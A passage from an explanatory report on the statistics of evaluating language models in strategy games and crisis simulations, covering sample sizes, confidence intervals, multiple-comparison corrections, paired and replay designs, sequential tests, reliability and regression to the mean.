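For rates of 50% and 70%, the two terms in the brackets are 1.36 and 0.57. The square of their sum is 3.72, and dividing this by 0.2² gives 93.

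| Claim | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| One model's rate, within 10 points | about 96 |
| One model's rate, within 5 points | about 384 |
| Telling 50% from 90% | 20 per model |
| Telling 50% from 70% | 93 per model |
| Telling 50% from 60% | 388 per model |
| Telling 10% from 20% | 199 per model |

A slightly simpler formula from Miller gives 17, 91 and 385 episodes for the three comparisons with 50%. Fisher's exact test is more conservative and gives about 25, 103 and 408. The choice of method matters much less than the size of the gap, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of episodes needed.

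The formula also shows how large a difference an existing study was likely to detect. With 49 runs per model, as in *Four Bridges*, two models' rates of a yes-or-no behaviour have to be about as far apart as 50% and 77%. With 14 per model, the number of seats in Payne's study, they have to be about as far apart as 50% and 95%. Eight episodes per model would not reliably separate a model that bluffs half the time from one that always bluffs.

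Finding no significant difference in such small studies is therefore weak evidence that the models are alike. When a small study does find a significant difference, it usually overestimates its size, because only a large observed difference could have reached significance.

Small samples can mislead just as badly about a single model. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested models on 119 Chinese chess positions, with three attempts at each, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 22.1%. Its score on random subsets of ten positions ranged from 3.3% to 43.3%.

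Experimenters can save many episodes by recording a graded score for each game, such as the share of announcements that a model kept, instead of a yes or no. If these shares have a standard deviation of 20 points between games, detecting a 10-point difference between two models takes about 63 games per model (2 × 2.8² × 0.2² / 0.1²). With a yes-or-no score, detecting a 10-point difference near 50% takes 388 games per model. The saving is smaller if the shares vary more from game to game, so a pilot run is useful for estimating their standard deviation.

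All these numbers assume independent episodes. If the episodes depend on each other, the number has to be multiplied by the design effect.

### Behaviour that never appears

Some of the most striking claims are about things a model never did, such as Claude's "red line" against total war. If a behavior never occurs in n independent episodes, the *rule of three* gives an upper bound on its rate of approximately 3/n, with 95% confidence. The bound comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ to 5% and solving for the rate p.

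In Fitoussi's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in none of 32 cases when the civilians at risk were American. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/32, so the true rate could still be about 9%. For Claude's 14 seats it gives 21%, slightly above the exact figure, because the rule slightly overestimates the bound for small samples. Showing that a model launches a nuclear strike in fewer than 1% of episodes would require 300 episodes without a strike, and showing a rate below 0.1% would require 3,000.

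The sample size n is the number of episodes, not the number of turns. If a model never launches a strike in 20 games totalling 3,000 turns, it has had only 20 independent opportunities to enter a crisis in which it might launch one.

### Intervals for small samples

Miller's intervals are built from the standard error and rely on the *central limit theorem*, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many tests of language models have too few observations for this to hold.

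In simulated tests with known true rates, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 observations, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also contained it too rarely. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval performed well even with very few observations.

The Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely and updates it with the data. After s episodes with the behaviour and f without it, the probabilities of the possible rates follow a curve called Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), which most statistical software can calculate. For seven bluffs in ten episodes, the interval is 39% to 89%, almost the same as the Wilson interval. The exact interval, which the last section used for the win records, is 35% to 93%. It contains the true rate at least as often as its stated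 confidence level, but it is usually wider than necessary.

To compare two models, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing a few thousand random rates from each model's Beta curve and subtracting one model's draws from the other's. The middle 95% of these differences is the interval. The same draws give the probability that one model's true rate is higher, which is often what readers want to know. In small samples, ordinary intervals for differences contained the true difference far too rarely.

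Their simulations of clustered data confirm the warning about few clusters. Clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters explicitly was accurate at every sample size.

Most game experiments have fewer than a few hundred episodes, so the Wilson or Bayesian interval is the better default. The choice of interval makes little difference for a rate near 50% with 100 episodes, but it matters a great deal when a model has done something in every episode or in none.

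### Many comparisons

A study of ten models contains 45 pairs. If all ten behaved identically, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 2.25 significant differences on average. Repeating those tests in each of five games would produce about 11. A researcher who reports only the significant pairs could therefore attribute a strategic character to several models when the differences are due to chance.

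The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 45 pairs needs a p-value of 0.0011 or less. *Holm's correction* gives the same protection against false positives but detects more real differences. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. It stops at the first result that is not below 0.05.

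The sample-size calculation has to include whichever correction is used. Telling a 50% rate from a 70% rate takes 93 episodes per model for a single pair of models, but about 200 if the pair must pass the Bonferroni threshold for 45 comparisons. Deciding in advance which few comparisons matter reduces the number of episodes needed. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, performs such corrections along with paired and clustered comparisons.

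### The seed counts of Mammadli and colleagues

Sample-size formulas need to know how much scores vary, and the best measurement of this for strategy games comes from Mammadli and colleagues. They ran ten open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) from the Granite, Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. Each pair of models played each of five games 300 times, at a temperature of 1.0. Every episode was a single round:

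- Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide a budget among several battlefields and the larger share wins each one
- Cournot Duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and their total output determines the price
- Stag Hunt, in which cooperating pays best but only if the other player cooperates too
- Vickrey Auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid
- Chicken, in which each player can dare or swerve and both lose most if both dare

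They first asked how many seeds it takes to rank pairs of models correctly. They drew smaller batches at random from the 300 seeds and checked how often the model that scored better in the batch also scored better in the full sample. Getting 95% of pairs to agree with the full sample took 20 seeds in Cournot Duopoly and 200 in Colonel Blotto.

The difference comes from how far apart the models' scores were. In Cournot Duopoly, average scores ranged from 7.8 to 48.9 on a scale of 0 to 100. In Colonel Blotto, nearly all models spread their budget evenly, and all ten averages were between 48.5 and 50.6. Ranking such similar models takes many seeds, and the order has little practical meaning.

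This test is easier to pass than it looks, because the batches come from the same 300 seeds they are compared with. A batch of 200 contains two thirds of the full sample, so their rankings will tend to agree even if the full sample's ranking is wrong. *M3-BENCH* has the same problem. Its model rankings after 30 episodes per pairing correlate above 0.95 with its rankings after 50, but those 50 include the first 30.

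Mammadli and colleagues therefore also calculated a *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true gap between two models that a study has an 80% chance of detecting. They adapted the formula from Miller. For two models that face the same M opponents, with K seeds against each:

minimum detectable effect = 2.80 × √[(ω² + σA²/K + σB²/K) / M]

The multiplier 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. σA² and σB² are the variances of each model's scores between seeds against the same opponent, and their contributions shrink as K, the number of seeds, grows. ω² measures how much the gap between the two models varies across opponents. Adding seeds does not reduce ω² because it is not divided by K.

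With ten models, each pair has M = 8 opponents in common. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, their standard deviation between seeds is 0.4 for both models, and the gap between the models has a standard deviation of 0.1 across opponents. These are invented but plausible values. With ten seeds per opponent, the formula gives 2.80 × √[(0.01 + 0.016 + 0.016) / 8] = 0.203, or about 20 points. Larger numbers of seeds give:

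| Seeds per opponent | Episodes per model | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 20.3 points |
| 50 | 400 | 12.7 points |
| 150 | 1,200 | 10.9 points |
| 300 | 2,400 | 10.4 points |
| unlimited | unlimited | 9.9 points |

Doubling the seeds from 150 to 300 lowers the detectable gap by half a point. Using 16 opponents with 75 seeds each instead of eight with 150 lowers it from 10.9 to 8.4 points with the same number of episodes.

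The real data showed the same pattern. The share of the 45 pairs with a detectable gap levelled off at about 150 seeds, and in some games the models never separated clearly, even with all 300. The levelling off probably means that variation between opponents had by then become the main source of uncertainty, so it doesn't show that 150 seeds are enough for a game experiment. The count is also per opponent, so 150 seeds mean 1,200 episodes per model in each comparison.

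The opponent term belongs in the formula only if the claim extends to untested opponents. For a fixed-setup claim about these eight opponents, ω² drops out, and 150 seeds are enough to detect a gap of 4.6 points in the example. For the wider claim, the formula is a little too optimistic because the eight opponents give only eight clusters. Using the t distribution would raise the 1.96 to 2.36.

The study also covers only models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the models newspapers write about. Stronger models may play more consistently, or they may all find the same best strategy and become harder to tell apart. The games last one round and involve no conversation, so small early differences can't grow as they do in a long crisis simulation. But a score averaged over many rounds may vary less than a score from one round.

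The analysis also measured how well models scored, but models can differ much more in style than in score. Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96% of its rounds of Chicken, while two other Granite models never did. A handful of episodes per model would be enough to detect a gap that large.

### Paired episodes and swapped seats

Experimenters comparing two models can often get the same precision from fewer episodes by giving both models the same scenarios. If model A faces an easy scenario and model B a hard one, the difference in difficulty adds to the apparent difference between the models. Subtracting B's score from A's within each shared scenario cancels out whatever made that scenario easy or hard for both.

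The more strongly the two models' scores rise and fall together, the fewer episodes this *paired design* needs. If the scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference, so half as many episodes are enough. (Miller gives the reduction as one third in an example with this correlation, but his formula yields one half.) Pairing removes only the variation that comes from the shared conditions, so it reduces the number of episodes only slightly when most of the variation comes from the models' own randomness.

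Grouping by scenario or prompt therefore makes some claims less precise and others more precise. In *Who Gets Named*, answers to the same prompt resembled each other, which widened the margin of error for comparisons between prompts. But because all four models answered every prompt, this resemblance made comparisons between models more precise. Applying the design effect to a comparison between models would widen its margin of error when it should be narrower.

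In games, a paired comparison should also match the seats the models play. *LocusRL* (2026), a study of language models trained for competitive games, had each version of a model play 60 games, ten in each of two seats against each of three opponents. With a similar schedule, each of Payne's three pairs of models would have played all seven scenarios twice, swapping sides in between. That would have taken 42 games, and no model could have seemed erratic merely because it played State Beta more often. The program could also have used the same random accidents for every pair.

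Poker researchers have taken this furthest. In *duplicate* poker, the players replay the same cards with the seats swapped, so that neither side benefits from better cards. A method called AIVAT estimates how much each card, and each choice by a player whose strategy is known, changed the expected result, and subtracts those changes from the final score. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), AIVAT does not bias the result, and in the original experiments it cut the number of trials needed by more than a factor of ten.

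*PokerSkill* (2026) reports that AIVAT made 5,000 hands played by language models as informative as about 150,000 without it. At $70 to $300 per 1,000 hands, that lowered the cost of testing one configuration from at least $10,500 to between $350 and $1,500.

The method needs known probabilities and a good estimate of what each position is worth, which poker has and most crisis simulations lack. It also corrects winnings, so it is much less useful for measuring how often a model bluffs, although dealing the same cards to every model still helps with that.

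### Replays from a saved position

Another way to hold conditions constant is to save a game in progress and continue it several times from the same point. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study whether the wording of a player's messages changes how others vote in Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden werewolves among them.

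They played 30 games with seven players each, all run by the same DeepSeek model, and saved the state at the start of every day. They then replayed each day many times while a second program reworded one player's messages without changing their content. One experiment made the wording simpler or more elaborate, and the other made it more blunt or more polite. Every living player took a turn as the reworded speaker, which produced 4,335 replays for about $195, or less than five cents each. Each of Liang's battle royale games cost about $16.

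The study's control is its most useful feature for other researchers. For every speaker and day, the study also included replays with the original wording. In these replays, 14% to 16% of the other players' votes differed from those in the original game, as did 9% to 10% of the choices of whom to target at night. Without this control, anyone who reworded a message and saw 16% of votes change would have attributed the changes to the new wording, even though about as many votes change without it.

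The effects of wording were small. Elaborate wording changed votes more often than a neutral paraphrase did, by 3.9 percentage points (p = 0.009). Because this was one of 15 tests, Holm's correction raised the p-value to 0.13, and no other effect survived the correction either.

Li and colleagues treated the 30 games as the independent units in this calculation because replays of the same game share its history. Thousands of replays can measure very precisely what happens in those 30 games, but they cannot make up for the small number of games.

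The same technique could test a claim about strategic character. A researcher could save a crisis simulation just before a decisive turn, give each model the same role and replay the turn 50 times per model. This would show how differently the models act in that position, using a fraction of the computation needed for 50 full games. It would not show how often each model gets into such a position, which may be the main difference between a cautious model and an aggressive one. A sensible study would combine replays from many saved games with some complete episodes.

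### Why temperature 0 does not remove chance

Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, doesn't eliminate chance. The model's output still varies because the way the hardware batches requests affects how it rounds numbers, and a tiny rounding difference can change which piece of text ranks as most probable.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of a programming agent usually diverge within the first few percent of the text and then follow different strategies. In their tests, lowering the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs and sometimes increased it.

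The second reason is that temperature 0 changes the behaviour under study. Suppose a model's whole decision is one word, and it picks "threaten" with a probability of 60%. At temperature 0 it would threaten every time, and a researcher would report a rate of 100% for a model that holds back 40% of the time in normal use. Bjarnason and colleagues saw a large shift of this kind in one agent, whose success rate fell from 31.4% at temperature 1 to 20.4% at temperature 0. Miller also advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise.

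When temperature 0 does make a model nearly consistent, rerunning a scenario adds almost no information. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, gave each model 225 short scenarios, 30 times each, at temperature 0. Treating all 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small. A researcher should use the temperature at which people use the model and run enough seeds.

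### Stopping rules fixed in advance

A final source of false findings is using the results to decide when to stop. Suppose a researcher plans 100 episodes per model, tests the difference after every 20, and stops as soon as the p-value is below 0.05. Each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, but the overall chance across five tests is about 14%. With ten tests, it is about 19%. A researcher can make this mistake without intending to deceive, since stopping when the answer seems clear feels like a way to avoid running unnecessary episodes.

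The simplest protection is to write down, before the first episode runs, the number of episodes, the behaviour to be counted, and how crashed or unfinished games will be treated. The results then include every episode, even the uninteresting ones. The plan also needs a budget that covers all the episodes. During the reruns for *Unsatz*, the accounts with the model providers ran out of credit, and 34 of 80 episodes had to go through a different service. For a strategy game, switching services could amount to changing the setup halfway through.

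When episodes take many resources to run, fixing the number in advance can be wasteful, because a very large difference will be obvious long before the end. *Sequential* tests let a researcher check after every episode without inflating the error rate. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains one kind, the *e-value*, as the winnings of someone betting against the hypothesis of no effect in a game that would be fair if that hypothesis were true.

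To test whether a model bluffs more than half the time, a researcher might start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by 1.4 after every episode with a bluff and by 0.6 after every episode without one. If the true rate is 50%, the stake stays the same on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however many episodes the researcher runs, so reaching 20 is evidence at the 5% level.

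Seven bluffs in ten episodes bring the stake to 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, or only 2.3, which fits the earlier finding that ten episodes provide very little evidence. If the proportion of bluffs stays at 70%, the stake reaches 12 after 30 episodes and 27 after 40. Testing a model whose true bluffing rate is 70% will take about 40 episodes on average, but an unlucky run can take much longer. These multipliers suit a rate of about 70%, and the researcher has to choose them before seeing the episodes they apply to.

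*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) reports that such a test remains valid even if it is stopped because the money ran out. The test requires independent scores, so in a strategy game the bets have to be on whole episodes rather than turns. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) adds that users still have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter to them, which often takes expert knowledge of the subject. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) combines a sequential test with the AIVAT correction for luck and reports a combined saving of a factor of 74 in games with hidden information.

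## Testing whether differences between models repeat, with methods from personality psychology

A significant difference between two models shows that chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Calling one model the hawk and another the honest one also implies that new episodes would rank the models in much the same order. Personality psychologists have tested claims like this about people for about a century. Their main tool is *reliability*, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between the people, or here between the models.

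### The split-half test

The easiest way to measure reliability is to split each model's episodes into two halves and check whether the halves agree. Suppose six models each play 40 episodes in one setup, and a researcher counts bluffs separately in the odd-numbered and even-numbered episodes. These numbers are invented:

| Model | Bluffs in 20 odd episodes | Bluffs in 20 even episodes |
|---|---|---|
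| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 9 |
| D | 7 | 7 |
| E | 9 | 5 |
| F | 9 | 9 |

The *correlation* between the halves is 1 if the differences between models match perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated. Both columns average 6 bluffs, or 30%. Subtracting 6 from every count and multiplying each model's two deviations gives 8, 8, −3, 1, −3 and 9, which add up to 20. The squared deviations add up to 40 in each column, so the correlation is 20/40 = 0.5. A and B bluff less than F in both halves, but E ranks well above C in the odd episodes and below it in the even ones.

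Splitting the episodes into odd and even is better than splitting the experiment into first and second halves, because a provider may update a model partway through. It works badly if the schedule alternates, for example if a model always plays the aggressor in odd-numbered games. Splitting at random many times and averaging the correlations avoids both problems. The episodes also have to be independent. In Liang's battle royale, where models carried notes from game to game, the halves would agree partly because the same notes influenced both.

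Even a perfect split-half correlation shows only that differences between models repeat within one setup at one time. Lin distinguishes *test-retest reliability*, which requires repeating the test on a separate occasion, from *parallel-forms reliability*, which requires prompts that differ in wording but not in meaning, and splitting a single batch of episodes tests neither.

### From a correlation to a number of episodes

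A model's score in one half is its true rate in this setup plus chance. Let V be the variance of the true rates between models, and E the chance variance of a single episode. Averaging over h episodes reduces the chance variance to E/h. Chance in the odd episodes is independent of chance in the even ones, so only the true rates make the two halves agree, and the expected correlation is V / (V + E/h). Multiplying the top and bottom by h/V turns this into h / (h + k), where k = E/V. The same reasoning gives the reliability of all n episodes:

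R = n / (n + k)

This is a version of the *Spearman-Brown formula*, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 between halves of 20 episodes means that k is 20, so the reliability of all 40 episodes is 40/60, or 0.67. Solving for n gives the number of episodes needed for a chosen reliability:

n = kR / (1 − R)

For a yes-or-no behaviour, k depends only on the average rate and the spread of the true rates. Suppose the models bluff in 30% of episodes on average and their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Then V is 0.1² = 0.01. The chance variance E is the average of p(1 − p) over the models, which equals 0.3 × 0.7 − V = 0.20. So k = E/V = 20, and a reliability of 0.8 takes 20 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 80 episodes per model. If the standard deviation is only 5 points, V is 0.0025, E is 0.2075 and k is 83, so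 the same reliability takes 332 episodes per model.

| Episodes per model | Reliability if true rates differ by 10 points (SD) | Reliability if they differ by 5 points (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (seats per model in Payne's study) | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 49 (runs per model in *Four Bridges*) | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 80 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 332 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

The number of episodes at which R reaches one half is k itself, which baseball analysts call the stabilisation point.

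If the true rates follow a bell curve, a study with a reliability of 0.8 puts about 85% of pairs of models in the right order, compared with 75% at a reliability of 0.5 and 50% by chance. The ranking can therefore be good overall while the order of many individual pairs is still uncertain. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, two models picked at random differ by about 11 points on average, and detecting a gap of that size when the rates are near 30% takes about 260 episodes per model. Eighty episodes are enough to tell roughly which models bluff a lot and which bluff little, but usually not enough to tell whether the second-ranked model bluffs more than the third.

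The reliability of a single episode is 1/(1 + k). This is the intraclass correlation again, with models in place of games and episodes in place of turns. When k is 20, the reliability is about 0.05, so one episode is very weak evidence of how a model differs from the others.

### Why the choice of models matters

Reliability depends on the models being compared as well as on the game, because V changes with the choice of models. *Unsatz* gives a reliability of 0.94 for the share of scientific worlds that its nine agents solved. The two best agents solved 60% and 48%, and the other seven solved between 21% and 30%. Repeating the calculation for those seven, using the published scores and standard errors, gives a reliability of about 0.3, although every agent attempted the same 80 worlds.

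The same thing can happen with a character label. Adding one extremely peaceful model to a comparison raises the reliability of the aggression score without helping the test tell the other models apart. A paper that reports a reliability therefore has to list the models it compared. Someone who wants to rank three similar frontier models can't use the reliability from a study that also included much weaker ones.

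Psychologists call a situation *strong* if norms or conventions make nearly everyone act alike. *Proposal of a Nonlinear Interaction of Person and Situation (NIPS) model* compares strong situations to exam questions so easy or so hard that they cannot separate good students from bad ones. On one theory of aggression that it discusses, almost nobody reacts to very mild provocations and almost everybody reacts to very severe ones, so neither kind reveals differences between people. In Payne's simulation, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, so it may have been a strong situation for that behaviour. If so, ranking models by whether they used these weapons at all would work poorly, and a graded measure or a milder crisis would work better.

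### Why a handful of models is not enough

V is a variance across models, so the sample size for estimating it is the number of models, which stays the same however many episodes each model plays. Three models can be ranked in six ways, so the two halves of a three-model study will produce the same ranking by chance one time in six. For the six models in the example, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.5 runs from about −0.5 to 0.93.

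The uncertainty carries over into k. Suppose a researcher knew every tested model's true rate exactly, found a standard deviation of 10 points around an average of 30%, and wanted to apply the resulting k of 20 to other models of the same sort. If the rates follow a bell curve, results from ten models are compatible with a k from about 5 to 43, so a reliability of 0.8 could take anywhere from about 20 to 175 episodes. With three models, k could be anything from nearly zero to about 76, and the number of episodes could exceed 300. Real estimates of k are even less certain because the measured rates also vary by chance.

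A common mistake is to calculate k from the spread of the models' measured scores, which makes k too small. That spread includes chance, so it is larger than the spread of their true rates. In the example, the scores in each half have a standard deviation of 14 points, but the agreement between the halves implies a standard deviation of only 10 for the true rates. Someone who used 14 would get a k of 9.5 and plan 38 episodes per model instead of 80. Subtracting the chance variance, E/h, from the variance of the measured scores before calculating k corrects the error.

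Someone with only three or four models should probably not report a reliability. Comparing each pair of models directly, with intervals, answers the question without a value for V. A researcher who needs k for planning can run a pilot with ten or more models and then choose a k well above the estimate.

### How repeatable AI agents are

Two recent studies have measured how often AI agents repeat their own results. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had most of their agents attempt every question 64 times. They used GAIA, whose problems can require several steps and tools such as web search, and FRAMES, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. For each agent, they calculated an intraclass correlation across questions, which is high when the agent succeeds and fails on the same questions each time. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.77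 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. By the convention they follow, values above 0.75 are good and those below 0.5 are poor.

These intraclass correlations depend on how much results differ between questions, just as the earlier ones depended on how much models differed, so they don't directly measure an agent's steadiness. On GAIA's hardest questions, GPT-4o solved 6.6% and had an intraclass correlation of 0.30, while GPT-5 solved 44% and had one of 0.63. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable. But their figures imply a chance variance per attempt of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results on a given question varied more. GPT-4o's correlation was lower because it failed nearly every question, which left little difference between them.

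They also found that the estimate fell with more attempts. For GPT-4o on the hardest questions, it fell from 0.43 with two attempts per question to 0.30 with 64. They recommend 8 to 16 attempts for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning. Much of the fall seems to come from their formula, which treats all the variance in the questions' average scores as differences in difficulty, without subtracting the part due to chance.

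In *Unsatz*, the intraclass correlation between episodes on the same world was 0.69 for Gemini, 0.66 for DeepSeek, 0.45 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.55 for Claude Fable 5.1, which repeated only 20 worlds. A further episode had the same outcome as the first in 88% of cases for DeepSeek and Gemini and 78% for GPT and Claude. Much of DeepSeek's and Gemini's consistency came from failing most worlds every time. After solving a world in the first episode, they solved it again in only 70% of further episodes. An overall rate can still be stable when outcomes in particular worlds are not. DeepSeek solved 18, 18 and 16 worlds in its three rounds, and Gemini solved 17, 16 and 15.

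These are all single-agent tasks, in which nobody reacts to what the agent does, so strategic behaviour may well repeat less than performance on these tasks. The tasks also measure success rather than style. An intraclass correlation of 0.66 between worlds shows that some worlds are consistently harder for DeepSeek than others. It doesn't measure the share of variance *between models*, which is needed to support a claim about character.

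### The person-situation debate

The calculations so far all take place in one setup. Since their earliest studies, psychologists have found that differences between people carry over from one situation to another less than they expected. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recalls that Theodore Newcomb tracked how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp and reported in 1929 that the average correlation between situations was about 0.14. Mischel's book *Personality and Assessment* (1968) reviewed several such studies and, according to Fleeson (2004) in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, consistently found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. The most talkative people at a party, for instance, are unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. Many psychologists took the book as an attack on the whole idea of personality,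 which Mischel considers a misreading.

Seymour Epstein argued in 1979 that a single occasion gives an unreliable measurement. Diener and Larsen report in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* that when he averaged people's behaviour over more occasions, reliability rose for several kinds of response, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts.

The reply to Epstein is that averaging over occasions removes chance variation but cannot create consistency between situations. Mischel and Philip Peake observed college students' conscientiousness repeatedly in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library. Each student behaved much the same over time within one type of situation, but could be more conscientious than most students in one type and less in another. If people's true levels in two situations correlate at 0.3, and each measurement has reliability R, the measured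 correlation will be about 0.3 × R. More occasions bring R closer to 1, so even ten thousand in each situation would raise the measured correlation only to about 0.3.

Averaging over many *situations* does give a reliable measure. With situations as the units in the Spearman-Brown formula, a correlation of 0.3 between single situations means that an average over ten has a reliability of 0.81. Even Newcomb's correlation of 0.14 gives 0.77 over his 21 situations. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, call such averages extremely useful for many purposes, but compare them to climate statistics, which show that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles but do not forecast the weather on a particular day. Similarly, an average over ten games could show that one model bluffs more than another overall, but only weakly predict how they would play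 in an eleventh.

Mischel and Shoda wanted to keep the information that averaging discards. They proposed that a person's character consists partly of stable *if-then profiles*. For example, a child might consistently become aggressive if an adult warns them, but not if another child is friendly. They tested this at a summer camp, where observers followed each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded five types of situation, such as teasing by another child or praise from an adult.

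For each situation, the researchers rescaled a child's behaviour relative to the other children's, which removed the effect that the situation had on everyone. They then computed each child's profile from two separate sets of encounters and correlated the two. This is a split-half test of the interaction part of a score. If departures from the group's pattern were only noise, the correlations would average zero. They averaged 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly, helpful talk, so the profiles were modestly stable overall, though those for helpful talk hardly repeated.

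Fleeson argues that both sides were right. In studies of this kind, people rated their own behaviour several times a day for weeks. A typical person's behaviour varied more between occasions than average behaviour varied between people, which supports the situation side. But people's averages in one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages in another, which supports the trait side. He therefore treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states, with a stable centre and a wide spread.

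His two findings are related through k. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (2026), differences between people accounted for 48% to 58% of the variance in momentary measures of five broad traits. That makes k about 1, so ten measurements give a reliability of about 0.9. In the yes-or-no bluffing example, k was 20. People used to judging others from a dozen encounters will therefore probably be overconfident when they judge a model from the same number of games.

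### A model that changes when there is a deadline

GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons far more often in Payne's games with a deadline, is a good test of these positions.

If the argument in Mischel's 1968 book is right, neither "restrained" nor "aggressive" is a useful description of GPT-5.2, because an observer who saw only the open-ended games would have predicted its behavior in the other games badly. It would be more useful to find out what in the situation caused the change. Epstein's approach would average over all the games. By that measure, GPT-5.2 is the least aggressive of the three models, having used tactical weapons in 64% of its seats, against 79% for Gemini and 86% for Claude. The average is a legitimate summary, but it doesn't describe how GPT-5.2 played in either kind of game.

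For Mischel and Shoda, the switch itself could be the trait. "Restrained without a deadline, aggressive with one" would describe a model's character if the pattern came back in new games and other models did not share it. The pattern may be distinctive, since GPT-5.2's average action rose far more under a deadline than Claude's did in Payne's data. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) raises the same issue for dialogue agents with personalities written into their prompts, whose changes between contexts could be a lack of consistency or the kind of adjustment that people make too.

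Researchers can use the if-then view to defend any label, because when a supposed hawk behaves peacefully, they can add a condition after the fact and call the result a profile. The view is testable only if they name the condition in advance and check it on new episodes. The condition also has to be one the model responds to. Mischel and Shoda warn that profiles will look random if researchers define situations by features that don't matter to the people in them, and they based their own categories on how children and staff at the camp described each other. In Payne's games, the condition might be the deadline or the instructions that came with it.

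Fleeson's view would describe GPT-5.2's actions by their spread as well as their average. "Erratic" could then mean that a model's actions have an unusually wide spread in one fixed setup. The measure has to be graded, such as the level of escalation, because the spread of a yes-or-no behaviour follows directly from its rate. If the scores follow a bell curve, showing that one model's spread is 1.5 times another's takes about 49 episodes per model. Extreme scores, which are common in crisis games, raise that number. In people, spread also seems to be less stable than the average. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, people's average level of neurotic experiences correlated at 0.96 from one week to the next, and the spread at 0.69.

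### How many episodes an if-then claim needs

The number of episodes needed depends on whether the claim is about one model alone or about how it differs from other models. The formula for comparing two models also works for showing that a single model behaves differently in two conditions. Detecting a rise from 20% to 80% takes about 10 episodes per condition, and detecting a rise from 30% to 50% takes 93.

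Showing that a model's change is *distinctive* takes many more episodes than showing that the model changed, because it means comparing two changes, and the chance variation in all four rates adds up. Suppose a deadline raises model A's rate of nuclear use from 30% to 70% and model B's from 30% to 50%. Detecting A's rise takes about 24 episodes per condition, but detecting that it is 20 points larger than B's takes about 173 per condition for each model, or about 690 in total.

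Researchers can easily miss this if they test each model separately. With 50 episodes per condition, A's rise would almost certainly be significant, but B's would not be nearly half the time. In those cases, they would be wrong to report that "only A responds to deadlines", because B responds too.

Ranking a group of models by how strongly they react means applying the reliability formula to each model's change between conditions. That change is the difference between two rates, so its chance variance is the sum of theirs, or about 0.4 for rates near 30%. If the true changes have a standard deviation of 20 points across models, k is 0.4/0.04 = 10, and a reliability of 0.8 takes 40 episodes per condition for each model. If the standard deviation is 10 points, k is 40 and the same reliability takes 160 episodes. Seven episodes per condition, about what Payne had for GPT-5.2, would give the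 changes a reliability of 0.41 if k is 10 and 0.15 if k is 40.

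## Correcting extreme results with methods from sports analytics

If a ranking has a reliability of 0.41, chance accounts for 59% of the variance in the scores and, on average, 59% of the top model's lead over the group average. If the same model played a second tournament, its luck would be different, so its lead would typically shrink to 41% of its former size. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Sports analysts deal with it every spring, when a few weeks of play produce records that nobody keeps up for a whole season.

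### Why the most striking model usually fades

Regression to the mean happens even if no model changes. Suppose ten models each have a 40% chance of bluffing in each episode, and each plays twelve episodes. There is about an 82% chance that at least one model will bluff in seven or more. An article about the tournament would probably call that model the bluffer, but in its next twelve episodes it would bluff about five times on average, like the others.

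*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) lists the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season. (A batting average is the share of official turns at bat that end in a hit.) The top eight players all did worse over the rest of the season, and nine of the other ten did better. Roberto Clemente, the leader, fell from .400 to .346 but still had the best average of the 18, so a shrinking lead doesn't mean that the leader was ordinary.

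Short contests exaggerate differences in both directions. The statistics blog Data Colada took the score after each quarter of American football games and scaled it up to a full game. The average result matched expectations at every length, but individual results differed most from expectations when scaled up from only one quarter.

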